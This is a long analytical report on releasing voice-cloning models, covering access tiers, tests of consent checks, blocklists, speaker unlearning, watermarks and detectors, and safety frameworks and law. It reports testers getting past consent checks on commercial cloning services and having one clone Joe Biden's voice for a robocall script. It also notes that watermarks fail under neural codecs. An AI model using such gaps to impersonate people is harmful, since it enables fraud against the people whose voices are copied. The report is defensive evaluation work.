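OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta held back better-quality voice cloning, but the public could already clone voices with other tools. In May 2023, a month before Meta announced Voicebox, McAfee reported that its researchers had tested cloning tools available online. Those tools were probably worse than Voice Engine, but a criminal with a frightened victim on the phone may not need the best available clone.

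It is harder to tell whether anyone used the time. OpenAI set out four goals in a March 2024 post and repeated them in another that June: phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts, exploring policies to protect people's voices, educating the public, and developing ways to trace the origin of recordings. Neither post set a deadline or a measure of progress, so there is no agreed way to judge whether the extra months achieved their purpose. Fraud figures don't settle the question either, because the FBI has published AI-related losses only for 2025.

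The dates also don't show what would have happened without the restraint. If Microsoft had published VALL-E's weights in January 2023, other developers could have built on them straight away, and free models might have reached the quality of Qwen3-TTS well before 2026. Several leading companies withholding their models at once may therefore have delayed free cloning for longer than any one of them could have alone. Restraint probably delayed high-quality free cloning by a year or more, but nobody has shown how much fraud this prevented.

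A developer in late 2026 has less to gain from waiting. If a new model is no better than Qwen3-TTS, withholding it gives no one extra time to prepare. If it is clearly better, Kyutai's six months is a more realistic estimate of the delay than the three years after VALL-E, because more laboratories now know how to build such models. A plan to withhold a model should specify what banks, telephone companies or the public should do in those months, and how the developer will know whether they have done it.

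### Matching test results to an access tier

Because developers can be wrong about a model's risks, the ability to reverse a release has a value of its own. In the Town A example from the previous section, an easier cloning tool added a net $82,500 a year to fraud losses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model would have this effect and an 80 percent chance that it would add nothing. If it publishes the weights and free rivals take two years to catch up, the expected added loss is:

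0.2 × 2 × $82,500 = $33,000

If the developer instead runs a service, notices the problem within three months and switches off cloning, the expected loss is:

0.2 × 0.25 × $82,500 = $4,125

Publishing the weights would have to bring at least $28,875 more in benefits than the service to make up the difference. The numbers are invented, and the second calculation assumes that the developer watches for misuse and will give up revenue to stop it. If the developer does neither, the service loses most of this advantage.

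When the evidence is uncertain, the calculation supports starting with a reversible access tier and opening further as results come in. It doesn't support staying closed indefinitely, because if more tests reduce the chance of added harm from 20 percent to 2 percent, the expected loss from open weights falls to $3,300, and fairly small benefits would justify publishing them.

The table below assumes that the developer has compared the new model with existing tools on the amount of audio needed, noisy recordings, live calls, languages, cost and ease of use.

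| Test result | Most open tier that is easy to defend | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Some of these comparisons are missing | Trusted partners | Partners use the developer's servers, and outside evaluators help to complete the tests |
| The model is far ahead of existing tools, and the consent check is untested or easy to fool | Preset voices for the public, and cloning for trusted partners | The developer gives banks samples and sets a date for reviewing the decision |
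| The model is ahead of existing tools, and the consent check works well in tests | Cloning with verified consent | Patients who can't speak have another route, and the service limits the total number of voices per account |
| The model is ahead only in one language | Cloning with verified consent in that language | The developer decides separately about a version without that language |
| The model is ahead in cloning, but the developer can remove the part that copies new voices | Open weights with preset voices | Outside experts have tried to restore cloning and found it no easier than using an existing free model |
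| The model is no better than existing self-service tools, but easier to use than free models | Cloning with verified consent | Self-service without a check would need a benefit that verified consent can't provide |
| The model is no better than existing free models on any of the comparisons, even after fine-tuning | Open weights | The developer has also compared it with an older baseline, to catch small increases that add up |
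| The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the model is ahead | Cloning with verified consent, if the check works | The developer tests more speakers before publishing the weights |

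## Testing the safeguards of a controlled service

A developer's case for offering voice cloning to the public depends largely on how well the service's safeguards work. For each safeguard, a tester needs to measure at least the share of unauthorised attempts that get through and the share of rightful users who are refused. Both are needed because a service could block every unauthorised attempt by refusing everyone.

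### The Consumer Reports assessment

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* describes a March 2025 test of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Researchers at the American nonprofit tried to clone an employee's voice with each service, using only publicly available recordings. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that they easily succeeded with four of the six. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

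Descript and Resemble AI both required a spoken phrase. NBC Miami reports that the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check but found Descript's somewhat effective. This difference probably explains why Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* counts five services with weak safeguards and Consumer Reports counts four. Descript had the best consent check, but it was also one of four companies that asked for only a name and an email address to open an account.

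Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small and that some companies did not answer the researchers' questions. Testing with one employee's voice can show that a service has no technical barrier, but not how often an existing barrier fails.

The closest 2026 equivalent covers only Speechify. In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify now shows users a script to read as well as a box to tick, but neither step establishes that the speaker has agreed. The federation's testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. The service accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds.

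The complaint argues for enforcement against one company, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry. OpenAI and Google, which were not among the original six, have since offered cloning with a spoken consent check.

### Spoken consent

A consent check can have three parts. Speech recognition software compares the speaker's words with the required statement to check whether the speaker agreed. Speaker verification software compares the voice with the reference audio to check whether the person who agreed is the person whose voice will be cloned. A liveness test looks for signs that someone is speaking at that moment. Consumer Reports recommends a unique script, which links the consent to a particular request.

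The false-acceptance rate is the share of unauthorised attempts that pass, and the false-rejection rate is the share of rightful users who fail. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 unauthorised attempts in a year and 400,000 requests from rightful users. These numbers, and the rates in the table, are invented:

| Setting | False-acceptance rate | Unauthorised clones | False-rejection rate | Rightful users refused |
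|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 500 | 2% | 8,000 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 100 | 6% | 24,000 |

Moving from the loose to the middle setting prevents 500 unauthorised clones but refuses another 4,000 legitimate users, or 8 for each clone prevented. Moving from the middle to the strict setting prevents 400 more clones but refuses another 16,000 legitimate users, or 40 for each. If staff can review each refusal by hand for $5, the strict setting costs $80,000 more than the middle one, or $200 per additional clone prevented. That may be worth paying if the clones would otherwise be used for fraud, but not if the refused users give up.

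Retries change both rates. If every unauthorised user could try three times, and each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, the share who eventually passed would be:

1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.5 percent

The service would then create about 1,500 unauthorised clones instead of 500. Retries would help rightful users who failed because of background noise, such as a passing lorry, but not someone whose stammer causes speech recognition errors every time. The tester should therefore report false rejections by accent, age and speech impairment, and count the people rejected as well as the rejected attempts.

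Measuring such low rates takes many trials. If none of 600 unauthorised attempts passes, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.5 percent (3 / 600). If the true rate is 0.5 percent, a test with 10,000 independent attempts would estimate it to within about 0.14 percentage points. As in a listening test, repeated attempts on a few voices provide less information than the same number spread across many people.

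A test of a safeguard applies only to the kinds of attempt it includes. A check that reliably rejects other people's natural voices may do much worse with artificial speech. In Tang and Groh's study, the best verification models accepted about 95 to 97 percent of clones. A developer should report results for natural and artificial voices separately, and an outside evaluator should repeat the test whenever better cloning models appear.

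### Asking for more audio than the model needs

A service can require a minute of reference audio even if its model needs only three seconds. The extra speech improves the clone and makes it easier to match the voice to the consent recording. The requirement also stops some users from cloning a person whose only public recording is a voicemail greeting.

In the invented towns used earlier to estimate exposure, raising the minimum from 3 seconds of speech to 60 would stop a stranger who depended on this service from cloning the voices of 250,000 people in Town A and 500,000 in Town B. It would not protect people with a lot of speech online, or anyone whose old voice messages an acquaintance has kept.

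Most rightful users can meet a one-minute minimum by reading aloud for a minute, but people who have lost their voice may have only a short clip from a family video. OpenAI's Voice Engine recreated a young patient's voice from a school video, and the model needed only 15 seconds of speech. If the video had contained no more than that, a one-minute rule would have excluded her.

A live reading is a more direct safeguard, because it requires the speaker to be present no matter how much of their speech is online. It discourages casual misuse, such as a teenager cloning a teacher's voice as a joke, but it excludes people who can no longer read aloud. Both rules therefore need an exception, such as the route through clinics described earlier.

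Once a live consent check works well, requiring a long recording adds little protection. A developer can test whether the added protection is worthwhile by running the check with reference clips of 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. If the false-acceptance rate stops falling at 15 seconds, better matching does not justify requiring a full minute. The developer should also survey patients to find out how many have less recorded speech than the proposed minimum.

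### Blocked voices

A blocklist stops users from cloning the voices of certain people, usually politicians and celebrities. The service stores a speaker embedding for each person on the list and compares every new reference clip with all of them. If any similarity score exceeds a threshold, the service refuses the request or sends it to a staff member.

The number of mistaken refusals grows with the list. If f is the chance that an unrelated customer matches one entry and n is the number of entries, the chance of at least one false match is:

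1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1 in 100,000, a list of 100 people would block about 0.1 percent of unrelated customers, and a list of 10,000 would block 9.5 percent, or about 38,000 of the 400,000 rightful users in the earlier example. The formula wrongly treats the comparisons as independent, since some customers have common-sounding voices that match many entries while others match none. But it shows why a service can easily protect a few hundred prominent people and would struggle to protect everyone who asks.

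A tester should measure how often the service recognises listed people from recordings not used to build the list, including short and noisy ones. The tester should also measure how often it refuses unlisted people, especially relatives and others who sound like someone on the list. The Consumer Federation of America reported that Speechify had no working block of this kind. The federation's testers used the service to clone Joe Biden's voice and have it deliver the message from a 2024 robocall that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

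Even a complete list of celebrity voices to block would not help prevent distress scams, which imitate private individuals. The service could let anyone register their voice to be blocked, but it would then have to store voice data from people who want nothing to do with it.

Websites that host recordings can run a similar comparison after someone has made a clone. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes a system that uses voice as an additional signal to find deepfakes of people who create content for the site. This works whichever model produced the speech, but it cannot check private telephone calls.

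### Training a model not to imitate someone

Speaker unlearning changes a model so that it no longer clones particular people. Removing their recordings from the training data is not enough. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained a model from scratch without ten speakers' recordings, and the similarity score for those speakers fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. The retrained model could still clone them from a clip, as it could other people whose recordings were not in its training data.

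In the paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Kim and colleagues instead trained the model to respond differently to the ten voices, using their own copy of Meta's Voicebox. They first had it read a text without any reference audio, which produced speech in a random voice. They then trained a second copy to produce that speech when it received the same text with a clip of one of the ten people. For everyone else, they continued the normal training. In the training objective, forgetting the ten voices had a weight of 0.8 and normal cloning had a weight of 0.2.

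This method, teacher-guided unlearning, reduced the similarity score for the ten speakers to 0.169, about the same as for real recordings of two different people. For other speakers, the score fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Listeners' similarity ratings for the ten speakers dropped from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5. The method worked about as well for one or three speakers as for ten. In a separate test, it reduced the score for a speaker outside the training data from 0.678 to 0.186.

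A later test on another model, F5-TTS, was much less encouraging. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied the same method using the original code. It compared the results with those of sample-guided unlearning, a simpler version from the paper that introduced the method, and with those of its own method, TruS.

| Method and model | Similarity for blocked speakers | Similarity for other speakers |
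|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided, Voicebox | 0.708 to 0.169 | 0.649 to 0.631 |
| Teacher-guided, F5-TTS | 0.657 to 0.510 | 0.678 to 0.549 |
| Sample-guided, F5-TTS | 0.657 to 0.106 | 0.678 to 0.290 |
| TruS, F5-TTS, speakers in the training data | 0.657 to 0.477 | Unchanged at 0.678 |
| TruS, F5-TTS, speakers outside the training data | 0.668 to 0.488 | Unchanged |

On F5-TTS, teacher-guided unlearning took 430 hours on two graphics processors, blocked the chosen speakers only partly and made clones of everyone else worse. Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may not have found the best settings for this one. Still, the results on the two models differ enough that a developer can't rely on the 2025 result without repeating the test.

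TruS needs no training. It compares the model's internal values for the blocked speaker's clip with the average for clips from 30 other people. The difference gives a direction s, scaled to length 1, that represents what is distinctive about the speaker. While the model generates speech, TruS removes most of that direction from the internal values x, at the layers and steps where the speaker differs most from the average:

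x′ = x − 1.2 × (x · s) × s

For example, if x = (3, 4) and s = (1, 0), then x · s = 3 and x′ = (3 − 3.6, 4) = (−0.6, 4). The distinctive part falls from 3 to −0.6, and the rest stays the same.

TruS leaves other people's clones unchanged because the service applies it only to clips from people who have opted out. The service must therefore recognise those people first, and if it can do that, it could refuse the request instead. The blocked clones also kept more than 70 percent of their original similarity scores, so a developer would need a listening test to find out whether they still pass for the speaker.

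The two methods also require different amounts of speech from the person who opts out. Kim and colleagues had an average of 20 minutes from each speaker and set aside 5 minutes for testing, so they trained on far more audio than cloning a voice requires. TruS needs only a single utterance. The main experiments in both papers tested blocking at most ten people at a time, whereas a popular service could receive thousands of requests.

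Kim and colleagues also warn that a model that refuses to imitate one person may stop working for someone who sounds similar. A fair test would include siblings and other people with similar voices, and would use recordings of the blocked speakers made on different days with different microphones.

### Identity checks and payment records

An identity check links an account to a real person. This helps investigators find the customer after a fraud and makes it harder for someone to return after a ban, though it may not prevent the first fraud. Consumer Reports recommends that companies collect a credit card number along with a name and email address.

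A small fee alone does little to prevent misuse. ElevenLabs charged $5 at the time of the 2025 assessment. Biometric Update's article dismisses that fee as a barrier, although the payment leaves a record. According to the federation, Speechify requires only an email address to open an account. It advertises voice cloning from $19 a month, so it presumably has subscribers' payment details, but the federation alleges that some of its paywalls are ineffective.

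To test traceability, evaluators could open 100 accounts with the company's permission, generate one recording with each, and give the recordings to staff who don't know which account made which. They would then measure the share that staff trace to the right account, the share they trace to the wrong one, and the time they take. The company should also count how many customers leave because they have no card or don't want to identify themselves, since some people who use a cloned voice to speak may have good reasons to keep their medical condition private.

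### Monitoring what users generate

A service can check the text before it generates speech and refuse requests that look like fraud. Consumer Reports calls such filters "semantic guardrails". When the federation tested Speechify with scripts from known scams, including a delivery fee, an urgent request from a boss and a grandchild asking for bail, the service read them all.

Blocking scam scripts without blocking legitimate ones is difficult. A novelist may write a scene in which a grandson needs bail, and a bank may want a recording for fraud-awareness training. A tester could submit 500 scam scripts and 5,000 ordinary ones that mention money, accidents or the police. The filter might block 400 of the scam scripts (80 percent) and 100 of the ordinary ones (2 percent).

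A filter that blocks 80 percent of attempts to read a scam script would still let through 100 of the 500 unauthorised clones in the earlier example. This assumes that the filter works equally well against everyone. People who get past a consent check may be more skilled and so better at avoiding the filter too, which makes it unsafe to multiply the two error rates. Testing the whole service, with consenting speakers and evaluators who report their findings privately to the company, gives a more reliable figure.

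Monitoring accounts can reveal problems that no single script shows, such as a customer who creates dozens of unrelated voices in a day. The main measure is how long the company takes to stop the activity after the first suspicious request. If a fraudulent distress call takes ten minutes, a two-day review would come too late to stop it, though it may prevent the next fraud.

### Watermarks and content credentials

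A watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a recording. People normally can't hear it, but a matching detector can find it. The pattern can carry a message, such as a number that identifies the account. Content credentials are a signed record of origin attached to a file. Google's service uses a SynthID watermark and content credentials that follow the C2PA standard.

A telephone call transmits the sound but not the file, so credentials never reach the person who answers. Watermarks are part of the sound, but compression can damage them. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares a new watermark, DeltaMark, with two existing ones. The table shows how often each detector found its watermark after compression:

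| Compression | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| AAC, 64 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A neural codec, highest of three quality settings | 91.0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| The same codec, lowest of the three settings | 55.2% | 0% | 96.5% |
| A second neural codec | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |

MP3 and AAC, the formats people most often use to share audio, did little harm to the watermark. Neural codecs, which use a trained network to rebuild the sound from a compact code, often destroyed it. *NeuMark* (2026) reports the same pattern for other watermarks. It also reports that changes in playback speed remain difficult for all the methods it compares.

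Finding a watermark is also easier than reading its message. At the lowest setting of the first neural codec, the detector found DeltaMark in 96.5 percent of recordings but recovered the whole message from only 56.5 percent. A company could tell that most of the recordings came from its service, but could identify the account for only slightly more than half of them. DeltaMark was also falsely detected in up to 1 percent of unmarked recordings, while the other two were never falsely detected.

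Watermarks can become more robust if developers train them on compressed speech. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), training with two neural codecs gave the broadest protection against other codecs, though detection did not exceed 90 percent for the two used in training. The new watermarks were moderately robust to noise and filtering, which both occur on telephone lines. Echo remained a problem, which matters if someone records a call from a loudspeaker.

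These results don't show how well SynthID or any other company's watermark would survive a call. A developer can find out by sending marked and unmarked speech through real telephone networks. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) offers a useful laboratory version of this test. Its training data covers 30 conditions, combining six speech codecs with five rates of packet loss (the share of small pieces of sound that never arrive).

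A watermark, however robust, helps only when someone checks for it. Consumer Reports recommends that each company provide a tool to detect its own audio, which could help police or journalists check a recording after the event. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a recording is genuine, because the speech may have come from a service that doesn't use one.

### Detectors

A detector looks for traces of artificial speech without needing a watermark, so in principle it can work on any model's output. Its accuracy depends on how closely the recording resembles the detector's training data. In *AUDDT* (2025), a pretrained detector averaged 70.73 percent accuracy across a range of speech datasets. It also labelled 82 percent of real recordings as fake when software had cleaned up the sound, which many phones and meeting apps do automatically.

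Compression causes detectors both to miss fake speech and to flag genuine speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a moderate loss of accuracy after MP3, AAC and Opus compression and a sharp loss after neural codecs. The most fragile detectors had learned to treat the traces of a neural codec as a sign of fakery, so they wrongly flagged more genuine speech when it had passed through such a codec.

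False alarms matter most where clones are rare. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from clones, and its detector catches 90 percent of the clones and wrongly flags 2 percent of real callers. The detector would flag 90 clones and 19,998 real callers, so only about one flagged call in 223 would come from a clone. The bank could use a flag to ask for another form of identification, but not to accuse anyone. If audio compression raised the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, the bank would ask nearly 100,000 real callers for more identification.

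A court needs reasons as well as a score. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) uses recordings from seven codec and transmission conditions to test simpler measurements that an expert could explain, including statistics of the lowest resonance of the speaker's throat and mouth. The paper recommends these statistics as supporting evidence because they remain stable under compression, but not as a standalone detector.

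### What remains after someone downloads the weights

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. Unlearning is a partial exception if the developer has used it to change the weights, although anyone who holds the weights can change them again. Detectors and the checks on hosting websites also remain, because other organisations run them.

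| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Spoken consent, live readings and minimum clip lengths | Gone |
| Blocked lists | Gone |
| Identity checks and payment records | Gone, except for any record of who downloaded the files |
| Monitoring of text and accounts | Gone |
| A watermark added after the model generates speech | Optional for the user |
| A watermark built into the weights | Present at first, but the user can alter the model |
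| Content credentials | Gone, because the developer keeps the signing key |
| Unlearning by further training | Present at first, but the user can alter the model |
| TruS and similar adjustments during generation | Optional for the user |
| Independent detectors and voice matching by hosting websites | Still available |

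## Using an audio threshold in release policy

The audio threshold, the amount of recorded speech a model needs to make a convincing clone, is worth reporting. But it is a poor basis for deciding which models need stricter release conditions, because many models now need only a few seconds. A developer who used it this way would set the rule in advance. For example, a model that needs 10 seconds of speech might require a consent check, while one that needs a minute would not.

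### The case for a limit in seconds

A tester can measure the threshold with consenting speakers, and an outside evaluator can repeat the test. If the developer publishes a minimum of 10 seconds before testing, it will have trouble arguing afterwards that 8 seconds is close enough.

People outside the field can also understand a threshold given in seconds of audio. A bank manager may not know whether a similarity score of 0.7 is worrying, but can easily see the risk if a voicemail greeting is enough to clone a customer's voice.

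The amount of speech a model needs also affects who can be targeted, because only some people have that much speech in public. In the invented Town A, the drop from 30 minutes to 60 seconds exposed far more people than any later drop. A rule requiring review of any model that needs less than a minute of speech would have worked well in 2017 and 2018, when the amount needed was falling from minutes to seconds.

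### Why a limit in seconds works poorly now

The audio threshold depends on the same-speaker rate chosen as the criterion. In the worked example of a listening test, clones reached a normalised rate of 0.8 with 15 seconds of audio. On the same fitted curve, they reach 0.7 with about 8 seconds and 0.9 with about 31. If a policy restricts models whose threshold is below 10 seconds, the developer has to restrict this model under a criterion of 0.7 but can release it freely under 0.8.

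A small error in the listening test also causes a large error in the threshold. Near the threshold in that example, doubling the clip length adds only about 9 percentage points to the share of "same" answers. An error of 5 points therefore changes the threshold by a factor of about 1.5, from 15 seconds to either 10 or 22.

A limit also stops distinguishing between models once nearly all of them need less audio than it specifies. Several free models already work from short clips, so a 10-second limit would probably restrict every good new model, and the developer might as well restrict voice cloning in general. A one-second limit would restrict very few models, but it would also protect few people, because a model that needs 3 seconds already exposes almost everyone in Town A who has any public recording of their voice.

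The threshold also doesn't account for whether a cloned voice can be used in live conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen and respond continuously, so they can follow pauses and interruptions. In September 2026, OpenAI offered one of these models to outside developers, with custom voices and telephone support (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Adding live conversation to a cloning service could help a fraudulent caller much more than reducing the audio it needs from 5 seconds to 3, but it wouldn't change the threshold.

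A test that uses calm sentences also doesn't measure emotional range. A caller pretending to be a relative in trouble needs a frightened voice, and a clip of someone chatting contains no example of one. Some services let customers add the emotion separately. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the documentation for its Gemini speech models, describes instructions that set the emotion, pace and volume of each turn. Customers can also use these instructions with copied voices.

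If the developer publishes the weights, other people can lower the threshold. Fine-tuning on one person takes more of that person's speech, but training the model further on thousands of other speakers could let it clone a new person's voice from a shorter clip. People could also replace a weak component, such as the speaker encoder that seems to limit the text-to-audio-video model on clips under 2 seconds. Before publishing weights, a developer should give a team a fixed budget, such as a month and $10,000 of computing, to try to lower the threshold, and base the release decision on the result.

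A simple number is also easy to repeat without its context. CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Can Create a Fake Loved One From 3 Seconds* (2026), a company blog post about a Lithuanian bill, repeats McAfee's 85 percent figure for three seconds of audio but calls it "accuracy", where McAfee called it a "match" and didn't define the term.

### Other possible triggers

| Trigger | What the tester measures | Main advantage | Main problem |
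|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a fixed 10-second clip | Similarity scores or, preferably, listeners' normalised same-speaker rate | Separates models that all work from 3 seconds | Someone has to choose the passing rate |
| Success with noisy public audio | The same rate, with clips from volunteers' own public posts | Closest to what a stranger could find | The recordings vary, so another tester can't repeat the test exactly |
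| Success with familiar listeners | The share of friends and relatives who accept the clone | Closest to a distress scam | Recruiting speakers together with their relatives is slow |
| Live conversion | The delay, and the share of listeners who accept the voice during a conversation | Covers an ability that recorded clips can't show | Many tools may already be fast enough |
| Cost per convincing call | The cost of labour and computing, divided by the share of listeners convinced | Combines ease of use, speed and quality | Depends on guesses about how criminals work |

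Testing models on clips of a fixed length reveals improvements that are missed by measuring only the minimum number of seconds a model needs. VALL-E and the older YourTTS both worked from 3 seconds of audio, but with 10 seconds, VALL-E's clones were clearly more similar to the speaker than YourTTS's. Similarity scores take little compute, so a developer can track them throughout training as an early warning. The release decision should still rest on listeners' judgements.

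Testing clones on people who know the speaker, such as relatives, would give the most relevant evidence about distress scams. The speaker and the listeners would all have to agree to take part, so the listeners would know they might hear a clone, unlike a parent who gets a fraudulent call. A company could run such a test once for a major model but probably not for every update.

The cost per convincing call falls when a tool becomes easier to use, even if the cloned voice sounds no better. Suppose making a clone with a free model takes an hour of work at $10 an hour, computing costs almost nothing, and half of the clones convince a listener. A convincing call then costs $10 / 0.5 = $20. An app that makes equally convincing clones in six minutes reduces the cost to $2. A better model that still takes an hour but convinces 75 percent of listeners reduces it only to about $13. The wage is a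 guess, but it cancels out when the tester compares two tools, so the app is ten times cheaper at any wage.

The best main trigger is whether a model can clone a voice from a 10-second clip, tested on both clean and noisy recordings. This requires only the listening test that the developer should run anyway. Live use and cost are better as additional checks, which can tighten the release conditions for a model that meets the main trigger.

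### A worked release rule

OpenAI already uses capability thresholds for cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level and so required stronger safeguards. A model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes what an attacker could do with the model. A rule for voice cloning can also describe this, by comparing the new model with the best one that criminals can already download.

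Suppose that a developer finishes testing a model in December 2026 and has adopted this rule:

If the new model's normalised same-speaker rate with 10-second clips could be more than 0.10 above that of the best free model, the developer keeps the weights private and offers cloning only with verified consent. These restrictions stay in place until a retest shows that the lead is 0.10 or less. The developer retests by 1 June 2027 and every six months after that.

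"Could be" means the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, which provides the safety margin. The tester clones the same 100 speakers with both models, using clean clips and then noisy ones, and applies the rule to the larger of the two leads.

In this invented example, the lead is larger on clean clips. Listeners answer "same" for 70 percent of pairs with the new model's clones and 60 percent with the free model's. With the same 90 and 10 percent rates for real recordings as in the earlier worked example, the new model's lead is:

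(0.70 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.125

With four judgements of each speaker, each model's result is worth about 250 independent judgements, again as in that example. The margin of error for the lead is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 250 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 250) / 0.80 ≈ 0.10

The lead is therefore between 0.02 and 0.23. Because 0.23 is above 0.10, the developer has to keep the weights private and require verified consent. This calculation assumes that the rates for real recordings are exact and that the two models' results are independent. Resampling the speakers would account for both models having cloned the same people, which usually narrows the interval.

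By June 2027, a better free model has appeared, and listeners answer "same" for 69 percent of its clones. The lead has shrunk to about 0.01, but with 100 speakers the margin of error is still about 0.10. The upper end of the range is therefore 0.11, and the restrictions stay. If the developer tests 400 speakers, the margin falls to 0.05 and the upper end to 0.06, which meets the rule. This gives developers who want to publish sooner a reason to test more people. The additional checks on live use, languages and ease of use still apply before the developer publishes the weights.

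The 0.10 figure is a judgement. At these control rates, it means 8 more listeners in every 100 accept the clone as the real person. A developer could choose a smaller figure if the model also works in live conversation, or a larger one if it mainly helps people who have lost their voices.

The full rule should also settle these points:

- The test includes the best version that the developer's own team can produce by fine-tuning within the fixed budget.
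- If outsiders can easily fool the consent check, only trusted partners get cloning.
- The developer retests early if it changes the model substantially, adds live conversation or finds serious misuse.
- If the developer misses a retest, the restrictions continue. Otherwise it could escape them by not testing.
- The limit on voices per account includes deleted and temporary ones. Google allows 200 stored voices per project, but leaves customers to manage temporary voices, which expire after seven days.

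Because the baseline keeps rising, the developer should also include the best free model of December 2026 in every retest, and call a wider review if its own model leads that one by more than, for example, 0.25.

A developer may still have to use a limit in seconds, perhaps because a customer's contract sets one. The developer should compare that limit with the lower end of the threshold's confidence interval. If the limit is 12 seconds and the estimated threshold is 15, with an interval of 10 to 21, the restrictions should apply because the model may need only 10 seconds of speech to clone a voice.

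### Dual-use guidance and developers' safety frameworks

Voice cloning falls outside the most serious risk categories in the main guidance for AI developers, so a developer can't rely on that guidance for a trigger.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as AI 800-1, sets out voluntary practices for "dual-use" models, which have both beneficial and dangerous uses. Its examples of misuse are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent, and do not include voice cloning. According to a later update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, the draft was still an active project in August 2025.

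Most voice models are also too small and specialised for the draft to cover. Its definition includes only models with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, while Pocket TTS has 100 million parameters and only generates speech. A footnote acknowledges that people can misuse smaller, specialised models too, but leaves them out of scope. A large general-purpose model that can also speak might meet the definition, so the guidance could apply to one model but not to another with the same ability to clone a voice.

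Some of NIST's advice is still useful for voice models. The draft considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already pose. According to the draft, cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm, and the number of parameters is an imprecise guide to what a model can do. The number of seconds of audio a voice model needs is an imprecise guide too.

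OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) lists "unauthorized voice generation" among the risks OpenAI evaluated before releasing the model's voice mode. During testing, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024). OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added software to detect when its speech departed from them. The company tested whether the model kept to an approved voice, but not how much audio it would need to copy someone else's.

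OpenAI manages its most serious risks through a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Some uses of cloned voices, such as a fake message from a politician, might have counted as persuasion. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped that category and now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects strongly to the removal of persuasion.

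OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Voice fraud is plausible and measurable, and it can be irreversible because a victim may never recover the money. But another cloning model adds little that is new when free ones already exist, and the harm is far below what OpenAI defines as severe, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The FBI put all AI-related fraud reported in 2025 at $893 million.

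Other large developers made similar choices. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic's framework focused on weapons of mass destruction and AI that automates AI research, and Meta's on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, but only in the sense of large-scale changes to people's beliefs and behaviour, so it did not cover a phone call that imitates someone's son.

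OpenAI's more recent work has focused on other dangers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, based on the Preparedness Framework, that explains how the company's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even the $129 million fraud alleged in the New York indictment was far smaller and consisted of many separate attempts. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework because Astra was approaching the critical level for cybersecurity.

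Frameworks designed for catastrophes can reasonably leave out voice cloning, since fraud usually harms one family or company at a time. But a developer may then have no published threshold for voice cloning, and could weaken a consent check without changing its main safety policy. A separate rule for voice models, such as the one above, would fill that gap.

### What the law requires

The main laws and proposals on cloned voices depend on consent, labelling or how someone uses the voice, not on how much audio a model needs.

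| Law or proposal | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026, with marking of older systems' output from 2 December | Labelling |
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | Issued in February 2024 | Consent of the person called |
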